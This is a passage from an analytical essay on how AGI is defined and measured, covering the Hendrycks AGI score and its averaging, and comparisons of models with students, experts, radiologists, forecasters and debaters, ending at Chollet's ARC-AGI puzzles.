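Developers work around the missing memory by putting weeks of correspondence or a whole program into the context window (the text a model can take into account at once), or by having software search a store of documents and paste in the relevant passages. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" because the system uses a strength to cover for a weakness and so looks more general than it is. They think long contexts take a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and stop working when a task needs weeks of accumulated detail. Search can hide both that the model couldn't recall a fact reliably and that it has no lasting record of its own experience.

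Whether a workaround should count depends partly on what the test is for. A program that saves every conversation to a file and searches it in each new session would reproduce a phone number or a list of 20 words perfectly after two days, which is more than most people could do. It could probably also apply a saved preference about commas. On behaviour alone, it might earn most of the ten points. This would be acceptable under DeepMind's framework, where how a system remembers doesn't matter. The AGI score's rules are less clear, because they ban external tools such as internet search, but a file built into the product might be a tool or part of the system under test. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a real solution could be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights.

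The objection to storing memories in a file is that it preserves information without making the model better at anything. People who remember last week's work have usually also become a little quicker at it, so a test of their recall is some evidence of how well they learn in general. A model with a file can pass the same test without having improved at the work. The blog post *Continual Learning* (November 2025) argues that workarounds create only an illusion of memory, citing a home robot that can't remember which plants it watered last week. But a simple log would solve the robot's problem, so the example is a weak argument against external storage, though a good one against relying on the context window, where old information disappears once the window is full.

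It seems reasonable to give the file credit for recall, provided it works at the same delay and at a tolerable cost. But the memory tests also mostly measure recall. Hardly anything in them would show whether a model improves with practice, even though Hendrycks and colleagues describe the ability as continual learning. A good filing system could therefore raise a model's score from zero to nearly ten without the model learning anything on the job. Assessors could address this by reporting the score with and without the file, and by adding a task on which people improve over several days.

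The difference could be large. AGI Society notes that GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 when the software kept Astra's reasoning between requests. But that is memory within a game, and it doesn't show that Astra would pass tests given days later.

### Averaging an uneven profile

Because the AGI score is a plain average, a system can score highly while lacking one of the ten abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system with an AGI score of 90% and a zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total. They also compare the mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest part, which is hard to reconcile with adding up the scores.

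Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, keeps the ten scores and changes the average. The method uses the generalised mean, which for ten scores *s*₁ to *s*₁₀, each out of 100, is

AGI(*p*) = ((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/*p*)

The exponent *p* controls how much a high score can make up for a low one. With *p* = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down more. The formula is undefined at *p* = 0, so its limit is used there, which is the geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores). With *p* = −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean, and as *p* goes to minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

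GPT-5's scores out of 100 are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. With *p* = 1, they average 57. With *p* = 0.5, the result is the square of the average of the scores' square roots. The roots add up to 70.05 and average 7.005, which gives a result of about 49. With *p* = 0, the scores are multiplied together, so the single zero makes the result zero. The result is also zero for every negative *p*.

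Fourati's single figure is the average of AGI(*p*) over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which is 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. These figures differ slightly from what the published scores would give, because Fourati starts from an average of 58% for GPT-5 and replaces each zero with 10⁻⁶. Without that replacement, GPT-5's score at *p* = 0 would be zero instead of the 16% in Fourati's table. Replacing zeros with one thousandth would give about 31%, so the score at *p* = 0 reflects the choice of replacement more than GPT-5's abilities. The overall figure is less sensitive to these choices, at about 22% for GPT-5 with true zeros and the published scores.

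A larger problem arises if GPT-5 gets even a little credit for memory storage. The table shows its results with the published score of zero, with one point out of ten, and with three, without replacing any zero with another value.

| Averaging rule | Memory storage 0 | Memory storage 1 | Memory storage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 1 (ordinary average) | 57 | 58 | 60 |
| *p* = 0.5 | 49 | 54 | 57 |
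| *p* = 0 (geometric mean) | 0 | 49 | 54 |
| *p* = −1 (harmonic mean) | 0 | 37 | 49 |
| Average over *p* from −1 to 1 | 22 | 48 | 54 |

An assessor could award a single point for remembering a limerick and a phone number, and that point more than doubles the coherence score. The next two points together add only six. The first point is unlikely to bring a system so much closer to general intelligence than the others do. Fourati is right that a total failure at one ability deserves more weight than an ordinary average gives it, but the measure exaggerates the difference between a score of zero and a score just above it.

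As outside evidence that 24% is the more realistic number, Fourati cites GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, which ranged from about 10% to 18% depending on the version. This is weak support, because a percentage of puzzles solved can't be compared directly with a percentage of human abilities. On GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific knowledge that Fourati also uses, the slightly newer GPT-5.1 scored 88.1%.

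The choice of average can also change which of two models is ahead. Fourati applies the method to 17 ordinary benchmarks, where GPT-5.1 has an arithmetic mean of 58.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 has 56.5. By the geometric mean, Claude leads by 42.3 to 39.7. GPT-5.1 falls behind mainly because it scored 1.0 on a set of hard competition mathematics and 3.5 on a test of understanding computer screens. Someone choosing a model for general office work might well prefer Claude because of GPT-5.1's low screen score, but the geometric mean is a poor guide for anyone who never needs the model to use a screen.

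All these rules give a score of 100 to a system with 100 on every ability, whatever the value of *p*. The dispute is therefore about how to describe how far a system is from 100. The choice of rule affects the threshold only if people start treating a lower score as AGI. With a threshold of 95%, for example, a system could qualify with half of its memory storage missing.

### Weights, graders and the well-educated adult

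The equal weights also make no difference at 100% but matter a good deal below it. GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to 50% if general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted half as much as the other seven abilities, and rise to 66% if they counted twice as much. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that their weighting is one of many reasonable ones. They chose equal weights to reward breadth and because nobody knows which abilities matter most in a machine. That is a fair defence of the ten main weights, but it doesn't explain the smaller ones, such as four points for speech recognition and one for adapting to a changed rule.

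Much of the grading depends on judgement. An assessor has to decide whether a diagram of an elephant is good enough or a synthetic voice sounds natural, and two careful people may disagree. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the descriptions and examples are clear enough for anyone to grade a system, and that readers can decide for themselves whether a grader was reasonable. They also argue that a fixed dataset goes out of date, whereas a description of a task lets assessors use the best tests available at the time. That flexibility is an advantage, but it also means that two published AGI scores are comparable only if the assessors were about equally strict. Having several people score the same model independently would show how much assessors differ. A disagreement over one point barely changes an ordinary average, but it could greatly change the result under Fourati's measure.

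By the paper's own account, the well-educated adult who would score 100% is someone highly proficient who has mastered everything in the tests, not someone with a college degree. Full marks on Raven's matrices, for example, require the 90th percentile, which only about one person in ten reaches. Other tasks compare the model with the typical educated adult, the students who sit an exam, or an average from a published study. On SPACE, the pass mark is 80%, lower than the 88.9% that people averaged on part of the test. A model also has to generate short videos, such as one of a bear catching a fish, which few people can do without special software. Hendrycks and colleagues use this task as a stand-in for imagination and admit it has no direct human equivalent.

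Hardly any individual would score 100%, and some people who are clearly generally intelligent would fall well short. A deaf professor would lose most of the points for hearing, and a blind professor would lose most of the points for vision. If the ten scores were combined using a geometric mean, a zero on either ability would make the total zero. A full score is good evidence of AGI in the ordinary sense of the term, because a system that earned it would have no obvious gap in the abilities tested, but a lower score is much weaker evidence that a system isn't an AGI.

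The paper also acknowledges that its examples are in English and lean towards American culture, and that its knowledge tests cover only some subjects. Aguilera Briones adds that the definition doesn't state whether a system may wait for a prompt before doing anything. It is therefore unclear whether a model that answers every question well but never starts a task by itself could be an AGI.

### Do human abilities carry over to machines?

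CHC theory describes which abilities vary together in people, but models' abilities may be organized differently. Hou and colleagues found that psychologists' categories predicted models' scores no better than random groupings of tasks did. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) cites research that ranked language models by their scores on psychological tests written for people and by their behavior on matching practical tasks. The two rankings differed, and for sexism and racism they were opposite. This result bears less directly on tests of memory or arithmetic, because the sexism and racism tests ask about attitudes, and a model can easily say one thing and do another. Still, a score on either kind of test describes how a model did on certain tasks, and using it to predict anything else takes separate evidence.

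Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. In people, reasoning on unfamiliar problems strongly predicts performance on other mental tests, so an assessor of human intelligence might reasonably give it extra weight. Hendrycks and colleagues borrow the list of human abilities but give this one the same 10% weight as the others, because the correlation may not hold for AI.

This answers the objection to the definition. If AGI means matching people, a list of human abilities is a sensible place to start, even if machines' abilities divide up quite differently. But it doesn't justify testing machines with the shortcuts that make human tests practical. A psychologist can test a person's memory with a list of words because people who remember words well tend to remember other things well. An assessor can't be sure that a model's performance on one memory task represents its performance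 on the rest, and would have to test many more of them directly.

### Newer models

The 57% score is for a model from August 2025. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the models of late 2026 have no official score. Results on other tests give some idea of which points may have changed. The definition links its adaptation task to ARC-AGI-3, on which GPT-6 Astra did very well, so the newest models could probably pass that task, which would add only one percentage point to the total.

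A model earns either four points or none for avoiding hallucination, which means making up facts. To earn them, it must hallucinate, without internet access, on fewer than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short and very specific factual questions. According to Khoja and Hiscott, GPT-5 did so on more than 30%, and Anthropic's models of the time did much better, though not because they knew more. In Fourati's collection of benchmarks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered only 29.3% of a revised version of SimpleQA correctly, against 34.9% for GPT-5.1. A model can meet the 5% limit by saying it doesn't know, even if it says so for every question.

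More recent figures come from AA-Omniscience, which measures how often a model guesses on questions it fails to answer correctly. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, lists the test on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

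These rates leave out the questions a model got right, so they overstate how often it hallucinates across the whole test. If a model answered half the questions correctly, a rate of 59% would mean it gave false answers to about 30% of all the questions. Gemini 4 Argon is below 5% by either measure. It would have a good chance of earning the four points, although SimpleQA has different questions and an assessor would still have to run it. GPT-6.2 Astra probably would not earn the points unless it knew nearly all the answers. The problem that Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to solve therefore seems close to solved in one leading model but far from solved in others.

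No comparable figures show how many of the ten points for memory storage a current model would earn. An assessor would have to decide whether the model's saved notes count as memory or as a tool, and then give it the delayed tests. The decision about the notes could by itself change a strong model's score by nearly ten points.

In October 2025, Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A later note on Khoja and Hiscott's essay says newer models have made Khoja more confident in those dates. A model with no memory storage can't score more than 90%, so the forecast can't come true until a model earns more than half of the ten points for memory storage.

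## Exams and contests: comparing models with students, PhDs and licensed professionals

Companies often describe models using the names people already have for levels of mental skill, such as student, trainee, PhD, licensed lawyer and world champion. A claim that a model has reached "undergraduate level" or "PhD level" sounds more concrete than a score out of 100 on ten abilities. Testing the claim requires giving the same questions to the model and to people who hold the rank.

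A rank such as "top engineer" often means little unless the institution is also specified. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, report that Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, compared Claude's programming ability to that of the company's top engineers. Changing either the rank or the company could change the result, since a junior programmer at a leading AI company may be better than a senior one elsewhere. The same is true of students at more and less selective universities, and of doctors at teaching hospitals and community hospitals. Researchers have compared models with people of different ranks on science questions, the American bar exam and medical scans, but have not separated those people by institution.

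### University courses

The largest test of the "undergraduate" claim comes from EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, Switzerland. Borges, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?*, collected 5,579 questions from the exams, assignments and exercise sessions of 50 EPFL courses. They put each question to GPT-4 in eight ways, such as asking directly or asking for the reasoning first. The most common of the eight answers was right 65.8% of the time. At least one of the eight was right for 85.1% of the questions. A student using GPT-4 could achieve roughly that score if they could always recognise a correct answer.

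Whether GPT-4 would have passed depends on the pass mark. The table shows the share of tested courses it would have passed in three EPFL programmes.

| Programme | Pass mark 50% | Pass mark 60% | Pass mark 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, bachelor's | 100% | 56% | 33% |
| Computer science, bachelor's | 92% | 67% | 50% |
| Computer science, master's | 100% | 83% | 50% |

GPT-4 did at least as well in the computer science master's courses as in the bachelor's courses. Borges and colleagues explain that bachelor's courses at EPFL involve more mathematical derivations, which GPT-4 did badly, while master's courses involve more text and code. Because a model can do better in courses that students find harder, calling it "undergraduate level" doesn't imply that it has mastered everything below that level and nothing above it.

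A university's pass mark is also a minimum, and most students may score well above it. Borges and colleagues had student scores for only 197 of their questions. GPT-4 tended to do well where students did well, but it failed some questions on which students averaged between 50% and 90%. The study also left out laboratory work, projects and questions with diagrams, so passing every course would not have been equivalent to earning a degree.

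In a smaller study, researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign gave the free version of ChatGPT a semester's work from an undergraduate control systems course. AlphaGalileo's *Using ChatGPT, students might pass a course, but with a cost* reports that ChatGPT finished with 82, compared with a class average of 84.85. Its strengths were very different from the average student's, with an A on structured problems but only 62 on open-ended ones.

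These scores are out of date. When EPFL researchers published *Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?* (2024), they already expected a repeat of the study to produce higher scores. According to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*, the best models equal or exceed the human baseline on benchmarks including MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school, university and professional subjects.

Neither university study shows how a model compares with students elsewhere. GPT-4's 65.8% at EPFL and ChatGPT's 82 at Illinois came from different questions and marking, so the scores can't show which university's students are harder to match. To find out, researchers would have to give the same exam to the model and to students at several universities. If students averaged 75% at a selective university and 55% at a less selective one, a model that scored 65% would be below the first average and above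 the second. Without such data, "undergraduate level" can mean only that a model would pass certain courses at a named university.

### PhD-level science questions

Claims of "PhD level" often rest on GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be "Google-proof", or hard to answer by searching the web. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises the human scores. Experts who held or were studying for a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting questions on which they later spotted mistakes. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34%, although they had unrestricted web access and spent more than half an hour per question on average.

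Each question has four options, so guessing alone would score about 25%. If people know some answers and guess the rest, the clever outsiders who scored 34% knew about 12% of the answers, and the specialists who scored 65% knew about 53%. Correcting for guessing therefore widens the gap between the two groups.

Most reported model scores are for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. GPT-4 scored 39% on it when the test came out. GPT-5.1 scored 88.1% in late 2025, well above either figure for the experts. But the experts' figures are for the full set, while Diamond includes only questions that both of the experts who checked them got right and most of the non-experts got wrong.

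This selection makes the human baseline for Diamond difficult to interpret. Suppose every expert has a 70% chance of answering any question correctly. Two experts will both be right on 49% of the questions, and selecting only those questions gives them a score of 100%, but new experts would still get only 70% of them right. The 65% and 74% figures are for a different set of questions. A fair baseline needs experts who took no part in choosing the questions.

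GPT-5.1's lead is large enough that it probably matched specialists at this kind of question. The comparison understates the model's performance in one respect, because each expert answered questions in one field and the model answered questions in all three. A chemist who took the physics questions would count as a skilled non-expert. But "PhD level" describes the difficulty of the questions more accurately than it describes the model, because people earn a PhD through years of original research, while every GPQA question is multiple choice, with four options and a known answer.

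### The bar exam and its examinees

In March 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, around the 90th percentile. Law graduates take this exam to qualify as lawyers in many American states. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) compared the same score with different groups of test-takers.

The exam's organisers do not publish percentiles, and OpenAI did not explain where its figure came from. Martínez found that the figure fits a chart of results from the February sitting in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it. In February 2021, 426 of the 710 examinees in Illinois were repeating it. The median score on the Illinois charts was about 264 for a February sitting and 282 for a July one, so GPT-4 scored 34 points above the February median but only 16 above the July median. The table shows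 Martínez's estimates of GPT-4's percentile in three groups that are more suitable for comparison.

| Reference group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who took the exam in July | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time examinees | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Martínez's summary gives the 48th percentile instead of the 45th for those who passed. The figures for first-timers and for those who passed are less certain than the July one because Martínez had to assume that scores follow a bell curve and estimate its shape from published averages. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score, but the essay figures are even less reliable because Martínez found several problems with how the original testers had graded the essays.

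GPT-4 was on the border of Expert (the 90th percentile) on Morris and colleagues' capability levels when compared with February examinees, but the same answers put it slightly below Competent (the 50th) when compared with people who had qualified as lawyers. Those who passed are the best comparison group for a claim about lawyers, since many of the other examinees never became lawyers. Even those who passed are mostly beginners, so the exam doesn't show how GPT-4 compares with experienced lawyers or with lawyers at a particular kind of firm.

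Current models are far ahead of GPT-4 and would almost certainly score higher if tested now. Stanford HAI reports that recent models score 60% to 90% on tests of legal reasoning, tax, mortgage processing and corporate finance. But these percentages can't show how a model ranks among lawyers or accountants until those professionals take the same tests.

### Trainees and qualified radiologists

Radiology offers an unusually clear comparison of AI models with doctors at two levels of training. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, gave 50 difficult X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans to four board-certified radiologists, four trainees and five AI models. Each had to name the single most specific diagnosis, with one point for a correct answer and half a point for a partly correct one. The radiologists averaged 83% and the trainees 45%. The best model, GPT-5,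 scored 30%, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1%.

"Radiologist level" and "trainee level" were 38 points apart, so the claim that a model reads scans "like a doctor" is vague unless it specifies the rank. Datta and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases that separate novices from experts, so the radiologists' score of 83% does not mean that they misdiagnose one patient in six. The difference between the ranks is probably real, but four people per rank are too few to show how much radiologists differ from one another. A model that scored 80% or 85% might therefore be better than some radiologists and worse than others.

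Three months after GPT-5's test, Gemini 3 Pro overtook the trainees. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), by the same team, reports a score of 51% for the model's ordinary web version and an average of 57% over three runs at a higher reasoning setting. The cases were private and the instructions had not changed, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to memorised answers.

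The current version of the test, RadLE 2.0, has 200 cases, and test-takers also report how confident they are. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a confident correct diagnosis earns full points, a confident wrong one loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, while Claude Fable 5, the best of 16 models, scored 758. When the testers counted only correct diagnoses, Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched the radiologists.

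The two results are compatible because the scoring penalises wrong guesses. With 2,000 points for 200 cases, each case is worth up to ten points. Suppose two readers would each get 120 cases right. One answers every case with full confidence and scores 1,200 − 800 = 400. The other says "I don't know" to the 80 cases that would have been wrong and scores 1,200. They are equally skilled at recognising diseases, but a hospital could trust only the second to pass difficult cases to a colleague. The confidence-weighted score is therefore the better measure for unsupervised work, and on it the tested models had not reached the radiologists' level.

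Datta and colleagues grouped their readers by rank rather than by hospital, so their results can't show whether a model has matched radiologists at a community hospital but not those at a teaching hospital, who may see more rare diseases.

### Why a score can mean less for a model

A written radiology exam is useful because people who pass it have usually also spent years reading scans, so their answers indicate skills the exam doesn't test. A model can pass without those skills. AuntMinnie's *Optimized ChatGPT Turbo passes radiology board-style exam* describes a University of Toronto test in which a version of ChatGPT with web search correctly answered 90% of 150 text-only questions. The newer GPT-5 scored 30% on RadLE's images, lower than trainees. The two scores are not directly comparable, because RadLE's cases were harder and GPT-5 answered in a different format. But a person who scored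 90% on the written exam would probably read scans at least as well as a trainee.

Researchers therefore have to establish construct validity separately for models. Martínez makes a similar point about law. The bar exam covers general principles instead of the law of any one state, and legal work doesn't involve answering multiple-choice questions. People also take the exam without books, whereas a model has already processed a huge amount of text and can reproduce some of it. Fletcher and Khan object more broadly that benchmarks test "closed worlds" with clear questions and fixed rules, while people often show their intelligence when goals conflict and nobody has defined the problem. Researchers can partly answer this objection by testing models on tasks from professional jobs, as the benchmark GDPval does.

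Contamination, where a model has trained on the test questions, can raise its score without any gain in skill. Stanford HAI recounts that critics accused Meta in 2025 of training Llama 4 on test questions, which Meta disputed. Outsiders can't easily settle such disputes because they can't inspect the training data. As a more useful precaution, Datta and colleagues kept their cases private and ran reverse image searches, which found no copies in public collections.

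Faulty questions distort the scores of both people and models. GPQA's experts scored nine points higher when the testers discounted the questions they had found to be flawed. Stanford HAI cites a review of nine benchmarks that put the share of invalid questions between 2% and 42%. Its chart labels these figures "Precision@50", which normally refers to the 50 questions that a detection method ranked as most suspicious. If so, the share of bad questions in each whole benchmark is probably much lower. A model that gets 100% on a test with faulty questions has reproduced the mistakes in the answer key, which is a warning sign of contamination.

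The human data in these comparisons is often weaker than the model data. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, reviewed 115 human baselines and concluded that existing methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to support many claims of superhuman performance. They offer a checklist for designing, carrying out and reporting a baseline. Motivation matters as well as sample size, because people paid a flat hourly wage to answer questions online have little reason to struggle with a hard one. A model that outscores them may do so only because they didn't try very hard.

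Charts that combine benchmarks can hide these differences. Stanford HAI plots eleven benchmarks together and expresses the best model's score on each as a percentage of the human baseline. A score of 100% appears as human level whether the model matched specialists in science, as on GPQA Diamond, or the people who read the passages in a reading test.

Contamination and unmotivated human test-takers make a model look better than it is, while faulty questions, unfamiliar answer formats and tests built from questions that earlier models failed can make it look worse. None of these problems justifies dismissing every high score, but because of them, a lead of a few points over an undescribed group of "humans" is very weak evidence that the model is more capable.

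### Harder exams and unsolved problems

One way to address contamination is to ask questions that no model can have seen. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) began as a new set of very hard questions from many disciplines. Stanford HAI describes it as built to be difficult for AI and favourable to human experts. When Phan and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam* in January 2025, the best model scored 8%. Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). After the original exam, its makers released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it, according to Artificial Analysis's *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (October 2026).

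Although the exam was meant to favour experts, a score of 74.2% does not show how a model ranks against people. A historian might do well on the history questions and leave most of the mathematics blank, so a model could outscore every individual on the whole exam while scoring below a specialist in each field. A high total is therefore better evidence of breadth than of the depth that Hendrycks and colleagues mean by "expert level". Testing for that depth would require comparing the model with specialists subject by subject.

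Models have improved even faster at mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of exceptionally difficult problems whose answers a computer can check. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) reports that models reached 94% by September, so the test is close to saturation. Todd, who had expected faster progress than most people did, had predicted 32% by the end of the year.

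Unsolved problems have no answer key that could leak. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. On 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026), the model constructed exotic spheres, spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. The proof-checking language Lean confirms the main result, so its correctness does not depend on a grader's opinion.

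The reference group for an open mathematical problem is every mathematician who has tried to solve it. This comparison avoids most of the doubts about exam scores, because the model can't have memorised the proof, the people were highly motivated, and the problems were not too easy. It also answers the objection that "PhD-level" models only answer questions with known answers. AI has gone beyond PhD level on these problems by producing work that leading experts had not managed.

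An exam score is based on a known number of questions, whereas a famous proof is the best result from an unknown number of attempts. A model that attempted 500 open problems and solved two would have made history, despite failing on 99.6% of them. A mathematician's record would be similar, so this doesn't diminish the achievement, but it means nobody can convert the proof into a percentile. A fair comparison would also have to state how much computing the model used and what help people gave.

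Mathematics is also unusually suited to machines that can make many attempts, because a proof checker can easily reject the bad ones, whereas radiologists have no such checker. The success is therefore excellent evidence of performance in mathematics but much weaker evidence of generality. In 2025, according to Stanford HAI, a Google model won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a clock-reading test got 50.1% right, compared with 90.1% for people. Newer models may read clocks well, but these results show that skills that usually go together in people may not go together in a model.

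### Professional forecasters

Forecasting is another kind of test without an answer key, and it covers politics, business and science as well as mathematics. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares AI bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's score against the professionals in each season. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

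| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The gap in summer 2026 was tiny compared with the variation from question to question. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 94% of the time. The sample was too small to show whether one team was better or the two were equal.

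The bot team was made up of the ten best bots. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 against the same professionals, so anyone claiming that "AI" matches forecasters needs to specify which AI and which people. In the individual rankings, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. On this evidence, the best bots had caught up with a team of professionals when working as a team, but no single bot had caught up with the best individual professionals.

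Bots did better in an open competition on the same platform, the summer Metaculus Cup. In August, de Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that they held five of the top ten places. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) reports that AI systems finished first and second. De Neufville had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks they are close, partly because they have begun to solve important open problems in mathematics. He works with an AI forecasting company and so has an interest in the result, but the leaderboard supports his change of mind.

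Another comparison uses "superforecasters", people whose predictions have been exceptionally accurate over many questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best AI forecasters had probably matched them on the institute's own benchmark. Dominus (2026) disputed the meaning of part of that result in *The Copier Line*. Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters receive the current market price, which is already a good estimate of the probability. By August, the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters. Of those with enough completed market questions to judge, 442 did worse than the price, and none clearly beat it. The median superforecaster and a bot called Cassi came closest.

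A program that copied the price would therefore have matched or beaten them all. If superforecasters and bots both stay close to the price, they will get similar scores even if their skill differs. This is a strong objection to using the market questions as evidence of parity. The objection does not apply to questions without a market price, or to the results on Metaculus, where the narrowing gap is the better evidence.

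### Debate champions and professional canvassers

Persuasion has no answer key either, because the outcome is what another person thinks or does afterwards. Researchers have often tested models against weak opponents, a criticism Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues made of earlier work in *This House Debates AI*. They set a model against 20 experienced debaters instead of untrained volunteers.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something unrelated. The human persuaders were first members of the public, then the winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, and then 56 elite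 debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped to choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Change they produced (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

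The table shows how much a baseline depends on the people in it. The AI beat every group, but its lead over random members of the public was about twice its lead over coached debaters. Of the 275 people the researchers assessed individually, the best was a coached debater, whose estimated effect was four points below the AI's.

During coaching, 43 debaters studied their earlier conversations, practised against the AI and looked at what it would have written in their place. Afterwards they made about 50% more checkable claims per conversation, but their one-point improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

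The debaters had written 54 words per reply in about 95 seconds, while the AI had written 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers then limited the AI to about 51 words per reply and slowed it to about 92 seconds, it tied with the coached debaters. Its advantage therefore seems to come mainly from supplying more information in the same number of turns, rather than from choosing better words.

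Whether this speed counts as greater ability depends on the definition. Speed is one of the ten abilities on Hendrycks and colleagues' list, so by that definition a system that can produce five times as much relevant argument is more capable. The slowed-down version is a better test of whether a model reasons better than a debate champion, and it only matched the champions. Matching coached champions is still far above the "typical adult" standard in most AGI definitions.

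Hackenburg and colleagues also recruited canvassers from a British fundraising firm and measured real donations to Save the Children. The AI was more than three times as effective as the canvassers at raising money. Exams usually test a proxy for some other skill, but raising money is the canvassers' actual job. However, all the conversations took place in text, so the canvassers couldn't use their voices or physical presence. The experiment doesn't show how they would compare with the AI on the phone or at the door.

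## ARC-AGI: learning unfamiliar tasks as efficiently as people do

An exam score doesn't show how much preparation the candidate needed. If two students both get 90%, one after a weekend with the textbook and the other after three years of private tuition, the first is the faster learner. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet based a definition of intelligence on this difference. He argues that unlimited training data or built-in knowledge can make a system highly skilled at any number of tasks while leaving it almost unable to cope with a new one. High skill may therefore show only that the developer supplied a lot of data.

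Chollet instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills. To compare two systems, a tester has to account for their priors (the knowledge they start with), their experience (the data or practice they have had) and how far the test tasks differ from that experience. The more intelligent system acquires more skill from the same priors and experience. The comparison holds only for a stated range of tasks. For general AI, Chollet chose the range of human tasks, with people as the standard and human-like priors as the starting point.

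The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded in 2024, bases its definition of AGI on this idea. The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a person can, as efficiently as a person can. A model that knew more law than any lawyer would not qualify if it needed a million examples to learn a card game that a child can learn in ten minutes.

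*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a philosophical reply to Chollet, accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence comes down to it. An elderly judge who is slow to learn new software may still reason about a case better than any colleague. Chollet's definition deliberately excludes such accumulated ability, so it is better suited to predicting how a system will handle something new than to judging how useful it already is.

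### Grid puzzles, and how models learned them

Chollet's 2019 paper introduced a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. In one public puzzle, the first grid has green lines on a black background. In the second, every black area completely enclosed by green lines has turned yellow, and the rest stays black. Most people see the rule quickly. The puzzles draw only on "core knowledge", such as the ideas of an object and of inside and outside, so having read more books doesn't help a solver.

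ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but combined several rules in each puzzle. People took about 300 seconds on average to solve one, compared with 30 seconds for the first version. According to the forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, ARC Prize's website gave average human performance as 60% but didn't make clear which puzzles that covered.

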